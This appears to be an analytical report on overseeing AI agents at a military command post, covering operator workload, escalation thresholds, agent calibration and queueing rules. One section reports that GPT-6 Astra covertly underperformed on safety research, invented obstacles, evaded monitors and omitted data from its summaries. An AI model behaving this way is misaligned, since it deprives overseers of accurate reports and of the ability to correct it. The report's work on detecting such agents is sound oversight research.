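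Under attack, the post's fires agents send 240 requests an hour at 20 seconds each, so *a* is 1.33 (illustrative). With two operators, 28% of requests find both busy and go straight to the default action. Three operators reduce that to 11%, four to 3.5% and five to 0.9%. Those five would be busy only about a quarter of the time, so someone who staffed the post by how busy its operators look might remove three of them. The formula assumes that requests are independent, but forty agents watching the same raid would send theirs in bursts, so even five operators may be too few.

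### How many operators the post needs

The same illustrative figures give the post's total workload before the staff try to reduce the number of requests. In a quiet hour, 100 logistics requests take 6,000 seconds to answer, 30 evacuation requests take 3,600 and 10 fires requests take 200. The total is 9,800 seconds, enough to occupy 2.7 operators without a break. In an hour under attack, the fires requests take 4,800 seconds, which raises the total to 14,400 seconds, or 4.0 operators.

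Nobody can answer requests every second of an hour, so planners usually limit utilisation, the share of an operator's time that requests take up, to 70%. At that limit the post needs four operators when it is quiet and six under attack. With only four operators during an attack, all of them would be busy 100% of the time and would have no spare time to clear the backlog that builds up when requests arrive close together.

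Six operators are still too few for most real posts, because six is enough only if any operator can answer any request. If each operator handles only one kind, the post needs seven: three for logistics, two for evacuation and two for fires under attack. If the fires agents cannot wait, they need five operators of their own, and the other two groups need four between them. That makes nine people on duty, or 27 across three shifts a day, without cover for illness or leave. All these figures are illustrative.

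### Where the 70% limit comes from

Writers on drone control often base their limit on how many vehicles one operator can supervise on a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Each controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a significantly poorer grasp of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that being busy 70% of the time was a valid threshold for predicting a significant drop in performance.

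The limit predates the missile experiment, which supported it in a new setting. Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace the figure to work on air traffic control that Schmidt published in 1978. In Schmidt's simulations, the average delay to a task rose rapidly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy.

Part of that rise is arithmetic and would happen even if the operator were a machine. When requests reach one operator at random and vary widely in length, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average answering time, where *u* is utilisation. The average wait is therefore 2.3 times the average answering time at 70% utilisation, four times at 80% and nine times at 90%. The curve keeps getting steeper as utilisation rises, with no threshold at 70%.

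Errors may not jump when an operator is busy 70% of the time either. Lee and colleagues had 28 students prevent collisions in a simplified air traffic task, with work periods and breaks of varying length. The chance of an error rose roughly linearly, from about 28% when a student had been busy for a third of the time since the last break to about 36% at nine-tenths. The length of the breaks made no measurable difference, and errors did not build up over a session. But the students were untrained, failed about a third of the time, and worked in sessions of 20 minutes at most, so the results are poor evidence about a trained operator in the tenth hour of a shift.

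The 70% limit is therefore a sensible allowance for queues, but a commander has no reason to treat 68% as safe and 72% as dangerous. The period over which staff measure how busy operators are matters more. An hour that averages 67% can include ten minutes, perhaps during the raid, when every operator is fully busy.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence that one person can direct a large number of machines comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on robot swarms in cities. Its last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, used more than 300 robots, DARPA reported that December. On the day of the largest deployment, two teams divided a mock town, so no single person ran all the robots. One team brought 181 vehicles, while the other brought 140, later added 50 simulated ones, and split the work between two commanders.

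In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the team with two commanders and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm. On the main test days before the joint deployments, one commander at a time had 81 to 93 real drones and ground robots available, and sometimes simulated ones as well. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, launched a prepared plan, and then gave orders such as surveying a building. The software could choose which robots to send, and the robots found their own routes. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of the other team's system, uses the same exercise to examine whether a single operator can command more than 150 vehicles.

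To measure workload, Adams and colleagues fitted the commanders with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up their speech. Neural networks turned these readings and the noise level in the room into a score between 0 and 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (about 3%) showed overload, which amounts to roughly half an hour in all.

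The 3% figure is uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual load using an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Watching the swarm was a large part of the job, so the true share of overload could be much higher or lower. The two commanders were also far from typical, as both had helped develop the system since 2017. They also had help from other people, who changed the batteries, watched for safety and relayed messages.

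In these scores, the number of robots was a poor guide to overload. One commander was overloaded in 9% of the scores from a shift with 26 simulated vehicles, but in only 0.5% from a shift with about 90 real ones. The comparison is imperfect because the speech readings were missing for the smaller swarm. The longest spell of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came when technical faults kept the other commander from getting orders through, after the team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles.

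Commanders tended to become overloaded when they had to deal with robots one at a time, such as when blocked vehicles needed new orders or when they could not rely on the software to choose robots and had to pick them by hand. In one shift, a commander had to select only simulated drones from a list that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Late position reports also caused overload, and one commander described working with data at least half a minute old as "flying blind". Teammates who talked to the commanders added to the load. On the day that distinguished visitors watched, the commander hurried to keep as many robots as possible moving, and 16% of the scores showed overload while the visitors were there, compared with 5% afterwards.

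A swarm on one mission can move on a single order, like the thousand drones in formation, and what the commander learns from one robot helps in directing the rest. But an operator at the command post might go from a fuel route to a surgeon's waiting list to an unidentified aircraft, and has to understand each situation afresh. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation, but could not separate it from the rest of the interaction time.

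If the command post's answering times leave it out and it takes 20 seconds per request, the load rises to 12,600 seconds in a quiet hour and 21,800 under attack. At 70% utilisation, the post would then need five operators instead of four in a quiet hour, and nine instead of six under attack. These figures are all illustrative. OFFSET's moments of overload are better evidence about the post than OFFSET's successes, because the post's operators handle agents one at a time all day.

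### Where people depart from the formula

Orders to whole groups helped the OFFSET commanders. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a University of West Florida dissertation, found that people need to command agents in groups to supervise at a large scale. But the larger the team they run this way, the less they can see or direct any one agent. A logistics officer who approves new routes for thirty trucks with one click saves 29 interactions, but may not notice that one of the trucks is carrying blood.

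Perkins also explains why the older formulas overestimate fan-out. Neglect time combines how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator is willing to leave it. For illustration, suppose a fuel agent can work alone for two hours, but a nervous operator checks on it every 20 minutes and spends a minute each time. Its fan-out is about 20, however capable the software is. An overconfident operator might leave an agent alone for two hours when it needed help after 20 minutes. Perkins' model measures the two times separately. The robot's capability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the match between that capability and the operator's habits determines how close the team gets to it. Across three experiments, this model predicted the measured fan-out significantly better than the older ones. So better software won't let a commander cut the number of operators until the operators have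 learned how far to trust it.

Watching agents is a separate task from answering them, and the fan-out formula omits it unless the staff count each check as an interaction. A Coventry University experiment, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, tested watching alone by having 24 people monitor between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles in a suburb. The researchers settled on about five vehicles per person, according to TransportXtra's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?*. They attribute the wide range of earlier estimates, from two vehicles to 12, to studies that combined watching with intervening. At five agents each, the post would need 60 people just to watch its 300 agents (illustrative). Moving vehicles probably need closer watching than a supply agent does, but a handful of operators is so far short of 60 that the post must still leave most agents unwatched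 most of the time.

The number of agents can also change during a shift, as some fail and others join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how people react to such changes. Their 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying in a flock, in which one drone vanished partway through. They then named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

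In the first study, 16 people saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between clips. Compared with ratings for an unchanged flock of the same size, their workload ratings tended to be the same or higher after a small decrease and the same or lower after a small increase. Hunt and colleagues infer that strain lingers when a flock shrinks slowly, and that slow growth helps people adjust. The same pattern would also appear if people partly repeated their previous rating.

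The second study gave 18 people flocks of 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by up to 16 at a time. The effects on workload faded once the changes reached eight drones, but accuracy fell after large increases and rose after large decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately use a large change to relieve the strain left by a busy period. The evidence for this is weak, because the study used short clips of a task that, as they acknowledge, software could mostly do. The drop in accuracy after a sudden increase is more useful to a command post, where an attack more than doubles the number of requests (illustrative). If the commander has any notice of a raid, the extra operators should be at their desks before the requests arrive.

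## Setting the thresholds at which an agent must ask

Besides adding operators, a commander can have agents send fewer requests. An escalation threshold is the level of risk, doubt or cost above which an agent must ask a human. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, in which the attention an interruption takes must be weighed against the risk of letting the agent act.

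### What a human answer is worth

An agent should ask when the expected harm that human review avoids exceeds the cost of delay plus the price of the operator's time:

(p_agent − p_human) × L − D > λ × s

Here p_agent is the probability that the agent would choose wrongly, and p_human is the probability that an operator would. L is the loss from an error, D is the loss from waiting for an answer, s is the number of seconds the operator needs, and λ (lambda) is the value of one second of the operator's attention. The staff can measure losses in any unit, here called points, if they use it throughout.

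Suppose a fuel agent has two conflicting reports about a road, and an evacuation agent must choose between two hospitals for a patient who is getting worse. Each second of human attention counts as a loss of 0.1 points.

| Decision (all figures illustrative) | p_agent | p_human | L | D | s | Gain from asking | Price of asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply reroute | 0.05 | 0.02 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 3 | 6 | Does not ask |
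| Evacuation choice | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1,000 | 20 | 120 | 40 | 12 | Asks |

An operator would choose better than the agent in both cases. But reviewing the reroute saves only 3 points on average and uses a minute that is worth 6 points elsewhere.

At this illustrative rate, an hour of attention is worth 360 points, or 3.6 late fuel deliveries. If that seems absurd to the commander, some of the numbers are wrong. This check is useful because nobody can measure L. It is a judgment about how much worse one outcome is than another, and the commander should make it rather than the engineers who build the agent.

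Engineers can program the rule as a limit on the agent's error probability. The agent asks when p_agent is greater than p_human + (D + λ × s) / L. With illustrative numbers, this limit is 8% for the reroute and 7.2% for the evacuation choice. A wrong hospital does ten times as much harm as late fuel, but the limits are almost the same because the evacuation request takes longer to answer, the patient loses time while waiting, and operators get that choice wrong more often.

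*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler version, in which an agent should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − (loss from asking / loss from an error). If the loss from an error is four times the loss from asking, the agent should ask when that probability is below 75%. This version assumes that the human is always right and that waiting does no harm, so an agent that follows it will ask too often when either assumption fails.

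The first assumption is especially doubtful when operators are busy. If a rushed operator's error rate on the evacuation choice doubles to 8%, the gain from asking falls from 40 points to zero (illustrative figures), and the patient would do just as well if the agent chose at once. The staff therefore need to measure p_human during busy hours as well as quiet ones.

An agent must always ask about decisions that law or policy reserves to humans, however reliable it is and however busy the operators are. At the invented command post, these include every decision in consent mode, such as shooting at an unidentified aircraft or giving away an ammunition reserve. The staff should subtract the time for these requests from the attention budget (the operator time available in a period) before setting thresholds for other decisions.

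### Raising the price until the requests fit

The staff can find λ by trial. They start at zero, where agents ask whenever review would do any good, and add up the seconds the requests would take. If the total exceeds the attention budget, they raise λ and recalculate. The requests for which review does the least good per second of attention drop out first.

An operator who spends 70% of each hour on requests has 2,520 seconds for them. The next table shows how requests in a quiet hour at the post might vary with the threshold for asking.

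| λ (all figures illustrative) | Logistics requests that pass | Evacuation requests that pass | Fires requests that pass | Seconds per hour | Share of one operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9,800 | 272% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 70% | 100% | 4,520 | 126% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 40% | 100% | 2,240 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 25% | 100% | 1,340 | 37% |

A setting of 0.1 is the lowest in the table that keeps requests within one operator's capacity. It leaves 10 logistics, 12 evacuation and 10 fires requests an hour, at a post that previously needed four operators.

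The thresholds help less during an attack because they do not affect fires requests. They then cut the load from 14,400 seconds an hour to 6,840. If fires requests cannot wait and five operators handle only those, a sixth can handle everything else, so the post needs six people on duty instead of nine (illustrative).

Even these savings are probably overestimated, because the thresholds remove the easy requests and the ones that remain may take longer to answer. As an illustration, if the remaining logistics and evacuation requests took twice the previous average time, the quiet load would be 4,280 seconds, more than one operator can handle.

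The filter also lets errors through. If the 90 logistics requests that no longer reach an operator all resembled the reroute in the example, the post would make 2.7 more mistakes an hour, or about 65 a day (illustrative figures). Each mistake is acceptable under the rule on its own, so the commander also needs a limit on the combined effect of many small decisions.

When an attack begins and no extra operators are available, the threshold λ has to rise to keep demand within the budget. In the illustrative example, the evacuation agent would stop asking about its patient once λ passed 0.33 points a second. Agents would then have the most freedom when the situation was changing fastest. The commander should therefore set a ceiling on λ and call in more people when λ reaches it. Adjustable thresholds are already in commercial use. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites the restaurant-booking company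 OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules that staff can change when they are short-staffed.

A single value of λ is only an approximation, because a question does little harm when nobody else is waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* defines a "pairwise price of shared attention", the extra loss that two tasks incur because they share one human instead of having one each. Suppose a manager is free in half of all periods and two tasks are stuck until the manager answers. Each period of delay loses 4 points on one task and 1 point on the other. The manager answers the 4-point task first, so the other waits two extra periods on average and the pairwise price is 2 points. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy based on these prices had average losses 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. A command post could get part of that benefit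 by varying λ with the length of the queue, while treating the order in which operators answer as a separate problem.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of how good a threshold is. An agent can keep searching for an answer after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds one. In one worked case in the same paper, this option lowered the cost of asking early, so the best policy asked more often. The total cost fell from 3.60 to 3.55, but the chance that the human had to answer rose from 50% to 75%.

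### A test of question limits in customer service

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of limits on agents' questions. The researchers ran eight language models on 382 customer service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the customer and revealed preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per task. The researchers then gave them an interruption budget, a hard cap of one, two or three questions, after which the agent had to continue with the information it had.

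Zhang and colleagues counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. An AI judge assigned the extra units and agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Exchanges that company policy requires, such as checking a customer's identity, did not count towards the cap, much as the command post does not count attention given to reserved decisions.

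| Questions allowed per task | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Share kept of the reward that asking adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column is the better measure of the loss from the caps, because agents that asked nothing still earned most of the reward. A cap can therefore keep 86% of the total reward while losing half of the gain from asking.

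Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention used by only 16%. A gate that estimated each question's informativeness did not reduce it at all. In a later test on three models, adding the gate to the hard cap lowered the reward by 4.6 points (out of 100) for the same attention. Among the questions the gate approved, its estimates did not correlate with the judge's ratings of their value.

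That is a serious warning about the escalation rule, which also relies on an estimate of what an answer is worth. The gate used the model's own estimate of how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the customer's wishes, and ignored the harm from a mistake. The command post can do better by using error rates from checked decisions and the commander's figures for the losses mistakes would cause. It should still put a hard cap on the requests each agent can make under the rule, in case the estimates are bad.

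Zhang and colleagues also had the agent review each question before sending it. The agent compared the question with a stored record of the customer's earlier answers and the facts already found, then approved, replaced or blocked it. This reduced the demand on the customer's attention by a further 13% but lowered the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Review without the stored record lowered both the reward and the value of the questions for the same demand on attention.

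A command post could keep a similar record, so that an operator who has ruled on the use of a bridge is not asked again for the next truck. Entries would have to expire, as approvals do, and the record would have to separate facts from permissions. In the shopping tasks, the reviewing agent sometimes mistook options listed on a product page for the customer's preferences. A fuel agent could similarly mistake an open road on a map for one the commander wants it to use.

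The models differed greatly in how well they asked questions. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points of reward from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A cap on questions could suit one model but waste another's abilities, so the staff should reset it whenever they change models.

In customer service, a wrong purchase can be returned and the stakes vary little between orders. At a command post, a single blocked question might matter more than a thousand others, and an average reward would not show this. The simulated customers were also always available, each dealt with only one agent, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The savings were much smaller in a research task outside customer service, where caps of one to eight questions reduced the attention required by 16%, with a loss of 3.1 points. The results support capping routine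 logistics requests, but not requests about casualties or weapons.

### When an agent's confidence is wrong

A threshold on error probability works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. As an illustration, if the evacuation agent underestimates its chance of error by five percentage points, it should ask when the true chance exceeds 7.2% but won't until it exceeds 12.2%. At a true error rate of 12%, asking would gain 60 points, well above the 12 needed to justify a request, but the agent would not ask.

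DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured when eight models escalate decisions to a human. The models made predictions about hotel bookings, loan applications, offensive comments and film preferences, and the researchers told them how accurate such predictions were. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Two other models escalated so often that their estimated thresholds exceeded 100%. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

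These are older models, so the exact numbers are of little use for today's agents. But neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so a software update could change the number of requests even if the settings stay the same.

Models made better decisions about whether to ask when they were told that an error was four times as bad as a question and also had room to reason. GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87%. Another model, trained on worked examples, reached almost 100%, even in a field it had not trained on, but fell to about 84% without the accuracy figure supplied with each case. Training can therefore teach an agent to apply the escalation rule, but somebody still has to supply a sound error probability.

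Long tasks make that harder. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models research difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. An agent's tools also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence tend to make agents severely overconfident, while tools that check an answer keep their confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

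Training an agent on real outcomes can make its confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched whether it eventually finished a simulated household task. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling good and bad attempts at the same task apart.

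Poor calibration shows up only in decisions that no operator saw, so the staff have to check a random sample of them. Checking three reroutes an hour would take 180 seconds and raise the operator's load in quiet periods from 62% to 67% (illustrative). The staff can group the checked decisions by stated confidence and compare that confidence with each group's actual error rate. At 72 checks a day, serious overconfidence should become visible within days, but a problem that affects one decision in a thousand could stay hidden for months.

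### False alarms

Even a good trigger produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose logistics agents make 100 decisions an hour, five of them wrong, and a trigger flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. It would send an average of 14 requests an hour, about two-thirds of them about correct decisions.

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, this trade-off was hard to manage in the middle of a task. When they treated confidence below 80% at the halfway point as a sign of failure, the alarm missed 38% of failures, and 32% of its warnings were false. Raising the threshold to 90% caught almost every failure, but only because the alarm went off for nearly everything. At the end of the task, the 90% threshold caught 76% of failures, and only 12% of warnings were false.

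Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents switching between lines of search, so their confidence halfway through is often in a plan they later drop. Confidence was more reliable in coding tasks, where early actions change the files that later steps depend on and agents switch direction less often. A fuel agent comparing routes resembles the research agents because it can freely drop a route. The best time to apply its threshold is therefore after it settles on a plan and before it sends the first truck.

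False alarms show up as requests that operators approve unchanged. If operators approve 95% of one kind of request unchanged, the threshold for that kind is probably too low. But the approval rate could be just as high if operators had stopped reading the requests, so the staff should independently check a few of the approved decisions before raising the threshold.

### Problems that an agent does not report

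An agent may fail to ask because it has not noticed that anything is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a way to ask for them. The best model solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to work out what to ask. In those tasks, it asked for 61% of the missing or obscured information, and another model asked for only 14%.

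Those results date from April, and newer models do better. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test now gives Muse Wonder 1.0 a score of 80 and GPT-6 Astra 65. One April result probably still matters for planning. An agent found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read its instructions. A commander therefore can't settle most questions at a morning briefing, because many don't arise until the work is under way.

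An agent may also omit from its report a problem it has found. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist, usually without setting off the company's monitors. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that in one case the model left requested data out of an export and did not say so in its summary. Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

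A threshold on stated doubt cannot catch an agent that is wrong but states little doubt, and on the operators' screens that agent looks like one that is doing well. Possible signs include a fuel agent reporting a delivery while the depot's gauge stays low, or one agent asking far less often than others with the same work. A sudden drop in requests after a software update deserves as much attention as a sudden rise.

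### The agent's doubt and outside triggers

Instead of relying on the agent's own doubt, the staff can list fixed conditions that trigger a request to a human, and have separate software check for them. Illustrative conditions are a detour of more than 30 minutes, two sensors that disagree, or a patient whose pulse has changed since the agent picked a hospital. The software must read the data directly, because if the agent supplies the figures, an error in them can stop the trigger from firing.

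Fixed triggers still work when an agent is overconfident or silent, and the staff can test them before a battle. But they produce a request for every 31-minute detour, even an obviously sensible one, and miss any danger that nobody put on the list. An agent's own doubt can prompt a request about an unforeseen problem, such as a driver's message that makes no sense. Hathidara's results suggest that if training mainly teaches an agent which tasks are difficult, a fixed trigger on those kinds of task can do much of what the agent's doubt does, more reliably.

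The post should use both, letting an agent add a request when it is in doubt but never cancel one because it is confident. As an illustration, if each kind of trigger independently caught 60% of errors and flagged 5% of sound decisions, the two together would catch 84% of errors and flag almost 10% of sound decisions. The gain would be smaller in practice, because an agent and a trigger that use the same outdated map will miss the same minefield, so it is worth paying for at least one source of data that the agent does not use.

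An enemy who learns the fixed limits could use false sensor readings to set off hundreds of requests just before a raid, or use a deception that adds 29 minutes to every route without setting off any. The staff can keep the limits secret and change them from time to time. They should also set an alarm on the number of times each trigger fires, so that operators receive one warning about a possible attack on the sensors instead of a flood of requests.

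## Dividing operator time among competing requests

Thresholds and triggers determine which requests reach an operator, but several can still arrive in the same minute. Someone has to decide which to answer first, whether to drop one for another, and who should take each one. Most examples below use the command post's quiet hour. After filtering, one operator receives 10 fires requests that take 20 seconds each, 12 evacuation requests that take 120 seconds each and 10 logistics requests that take 60 seconds each (illustrative figures).

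### Rules for choosing the next request

The simplest rule is first come, first served. It works best when requests are similarly urgent and take about as long to handle, as at a desk that handles only fuel routes. Every request gets its turn, and agents can predict roughly how long they will wait. At a desk that handles mixed requests, though, an urgent request about an air-defence gun may have to wait behind a routine one about spare parts.

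Fixed priority ranks the kinds of request, and the operator always takes the highest-ranked request waiting. People can follow this rule without software, and it is best when one kind is nearly always more urgent than the next. It works badly when the kinds overlap in urgency. For example, if requests about patients rank above requests about trucks, the operator would choose a hospital for a stable patient before dealing with a truck carrying blood, even though the truck may matter more.

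Under the earliest-deadline rule, the operator answers the request with the nearest deadline first. This rule suits veto mode, where each request has a firm deadline and any answer before it is equally useful. If operators can pause and resume work without penalty, following this rule lets them meet every deadline whenever some order of work would make that possible.

Handling the request with the earliest deadline first can fail badly when the operator is overloaded. Suppose an evacuation request needs 120 seconds but expires in 100, and a logistics request needs 60 seconds and expires in 150 (illustrative figures). The operator starts with the evacuation request and misses both deadlines. Software can prevent this by sending requests that the operator can't finish in time straight to their default actions. The rule also ignores how much harm a missed deadline would do.

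The cμ rule ranks requests by the cost of each second of waiting divided by the time an answer takes. Here c is that cost, and μ is the number of such requests an operator can answer per second. *Queueing Systems* (Odoni, 2006), a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the theorem that this order minimises the total cost of delay. In an example from Technion's *Priority Queues* (2014), keeping one kind of customer waiting costs $3 a minute, and keeping another kind waiting costs $5. The $3 customers still go first because serving them takes half as long.

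At the command post, a logistics request should go ahead of an evacuation request if each second of delay does more than half as much harm as it would for the evacuation. The rule suits consent mode, where the harm from leaving an agent idle grows with every second. It assumes that harm grows at a steady rate, which is wrong for a patient who is stable for ten minutes and then bleeds to death.

Technion also sketches a version for requests that expire. Its score equals the total loss from never answering a request, divided by the time an answer takes. This score is a better guide when the operator is overloaded and some requests will inevitably expire.

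### How long each request waits

The wait for a given kind of request depends on three quantities. R is the average time left on whatever the operator is doing when a new request arrives, counting zero if the operator is idle. A is the share of the operator's time taken by higher-ranked requests. B is that share plus the share taken by requests of the same kind. If requests arrive at random and the operator finishes each answer before starting another, the formula is:

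average wait = R / ((1 − A) × (1 − B))

When answering times are constant, R is half the sum, over all kinds of request, of the arrival rate times the square of the answering time. For the command post that gives:

R = ½ × (10 × 20² + 12 × 120² + 10 × 60²) / 3,600 = 29.6 seconds

Fires requests take up 5.6% of the operator's time, evacuation 40% and logistics 16.7%, for a total utilisation *u* of 62%. If fires requests rank highest, A is 0 and B is 0.056 for them, so they wait 29.6 / 0.944, or about 31 seconds. If requests are handled first come, first served, the wait is R / (1 − *u*).

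| Rule (all figures illustrative) | Fires | Evacuation | Logistics | Average over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 78 s | 78 s | 78 s | 78 s |
| Shortest answer first | 31 s | 101 s | 40 s | 60 s |
| Fixed priority: fires, evacuation, logistics | 31 s | 57 s | 144 s | 76 s |
| The same, but fires may interrupt | 0.6 s | 57 s | 144 s | 67 s |

Handling the requests with the shortest answers first gives the lowest average wait of any rule that doesn't interrupt an answer in progress. The cμ rule gives the same order if a second of waiting is equally harmful for everyone. Compared with fixed priority, this order cuts the average wait by 16 seconds but makes patients wait 43 seconds longer, so minimizing the average wait is a poor goal for the post.

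Even with top priority, fires requests wait an average of 31 seconds, which may be too long when a drone is incoming. They wait because the operator is often already answering another request. For example, a fires request that arrives ten seconds into a 120-second evacuation answer has to wait the remaining 110 seconds. If fires requests can interrupt other requests, they wait only for each other, and their average wait falls below one second.

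Breaking long answers into shorter steps also helps. Evacuation answers account for about four-fifths of R. If the operator split each into two 60-second steps and could take a fires request between them, the average fires wait would fall to about 19 seconds (illustrative).

Real waits would probably be longer than those in the table because answering times vary. If answering times followed an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few very long ones, every wait in the table would double.

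### The cost of interrupting an operator

An operator who stops comparing two hospitals to deal with a possible drone has to recall afterwards what the patient needed and check what has changed. Switching tasks is therefore harder for this operator than TU Eindhoven's lecture notes on priority queues suggest. According to the notes, interrupting a machine may mean setting it up again or even ruin the product, while labour may switch jobs fairly easily.

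In the quiet hour, fires requests would interrupt about six other answers (illustrative). More than a quarter of evacuation answers would be interrupted at least once, and the average evacuation answer would take seven seconds longer. If the operator also needed 20 seconds to resume each interrupted task, utilisation would rise from 62% to 65%. These effects are small and worth accepting to cut the fires wait by half a minute. The greater danger is that an operator returns to the evacuation request and approves a plan based on what was true before the interruption. The screen should therefore save the operator's place and highlight anything that has changed.

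The 20 seconds is a guess, so the staff should measure it for their own operators. They should also let only fires requests interrupt an operator who is answering another request. If every urgent evacuation request could interrupt a less urgent one, an operator might leave many answers unfinished.

### How low-priority requests starve

Under fixed priority, a modest rise in important requests can make the lowest-ranked ones wait much longer. In an illustrative case, if evacuation requests rose from 12 to 20 an hour, the operator would be busy 89% of the time. Evacuation requests would wait just under three minutes on average, but the wait for logistics requests would rise from 2.4 minutes to almost 25.

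Odoni shows that once higher-ranked kinds of request need all of the operator's time, the waits for lower-ranked ones grow without limit. Suppose, for illustration, that fires requests rose to 120 an hour while the others stayed at their filtered rates. Fires would take 40 minutes of each hour, leaving 20 minutes for evacuation requests that need 24. The evacuation backlog would grow by two requests an hour, and the operator would never answer a logistics request.

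Starvation is easy to miss in veto mode because starved requests leave the queue when their veto windows close. The staff should therefore track, for each kind of request, the age of the oldest one waiting and how many expire unseen.

One way to keep low-ranked requests from waiting too long is to raise a request's rank as it waits, while keeping it below requests for fires. Another is to reserve some operator time for the lowest-ranked kind. As an illustration, ten minutes an hour would cover all ten logistics requests. In an overload, the reserved time would be taken from requests about patients, so the commander should decide in advance whether to protect that time.

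### Software that chooses which agent gets help

Queue rules rank the requests that agents have sent. Robotics researchers have also written software that monitors every robot and chooses which one a human should help, even if that robot has not requested help.

In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) taught software to imitate an operator's choices. The operator first drove one simulated robot through rooms full of hazards, and the robots learned to copy the driving. The operator then watched four robots and took over whichever seemed to need help most. From those choices the software learned to score each robot's situation. It assumed that the operator's chance of choosing robot *i* was e^(score of *i*) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all the robots. When the operator supervised 12 robots, the software regularly switched the operator to the one with the highest score.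 Finally, the robots retrained on the operator's actions.

In tests with a simulated operator, the software's top choice matched the true top choice 79% of the time. A simpler version matched it 32% of the time, because it treated every robot the operator had passed over as not needing help. Twelve human participants got significantly better results from the 12 robots with automatic switching than when they chose robots themselves. In a pilot test, Swamy and colleagues highlighted the suggested robot instead of switching to it, but users found this confusing and preferred automatic switching.

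At a command post, automatic switching would let software determine what the operator sees. It would also reproduce gaps in the operator's attention. If an operator seldom checked supply agents during training, the software would learn to show them rarely.

Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, calculated which robot to help from the costs and chances of failure. They treated the choice as a restless bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits. The bandits are "restless" because their condition changes even when nobody plays them, just as a robot may get stuck while an operator is busy elsewhere. The method works as follows:

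1. For each robot, estimate the chance that it will advance or get stuck in each situation, both with and without an operator's help, and what each situation costs.
2. For each situation, find the price of an operator's time at which helping and not helping are equally good. This price is called the Whittle index.
3. At each moment, look up the index for every robot and send the available operators to the robots with the highest positive values.

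The index resembles λ, the value that the escalation rule assigns to a second of attention. Instead of using one value for all robots, the method calculates, for each robot, the highest value at which helping that robot would still be worthwhile.

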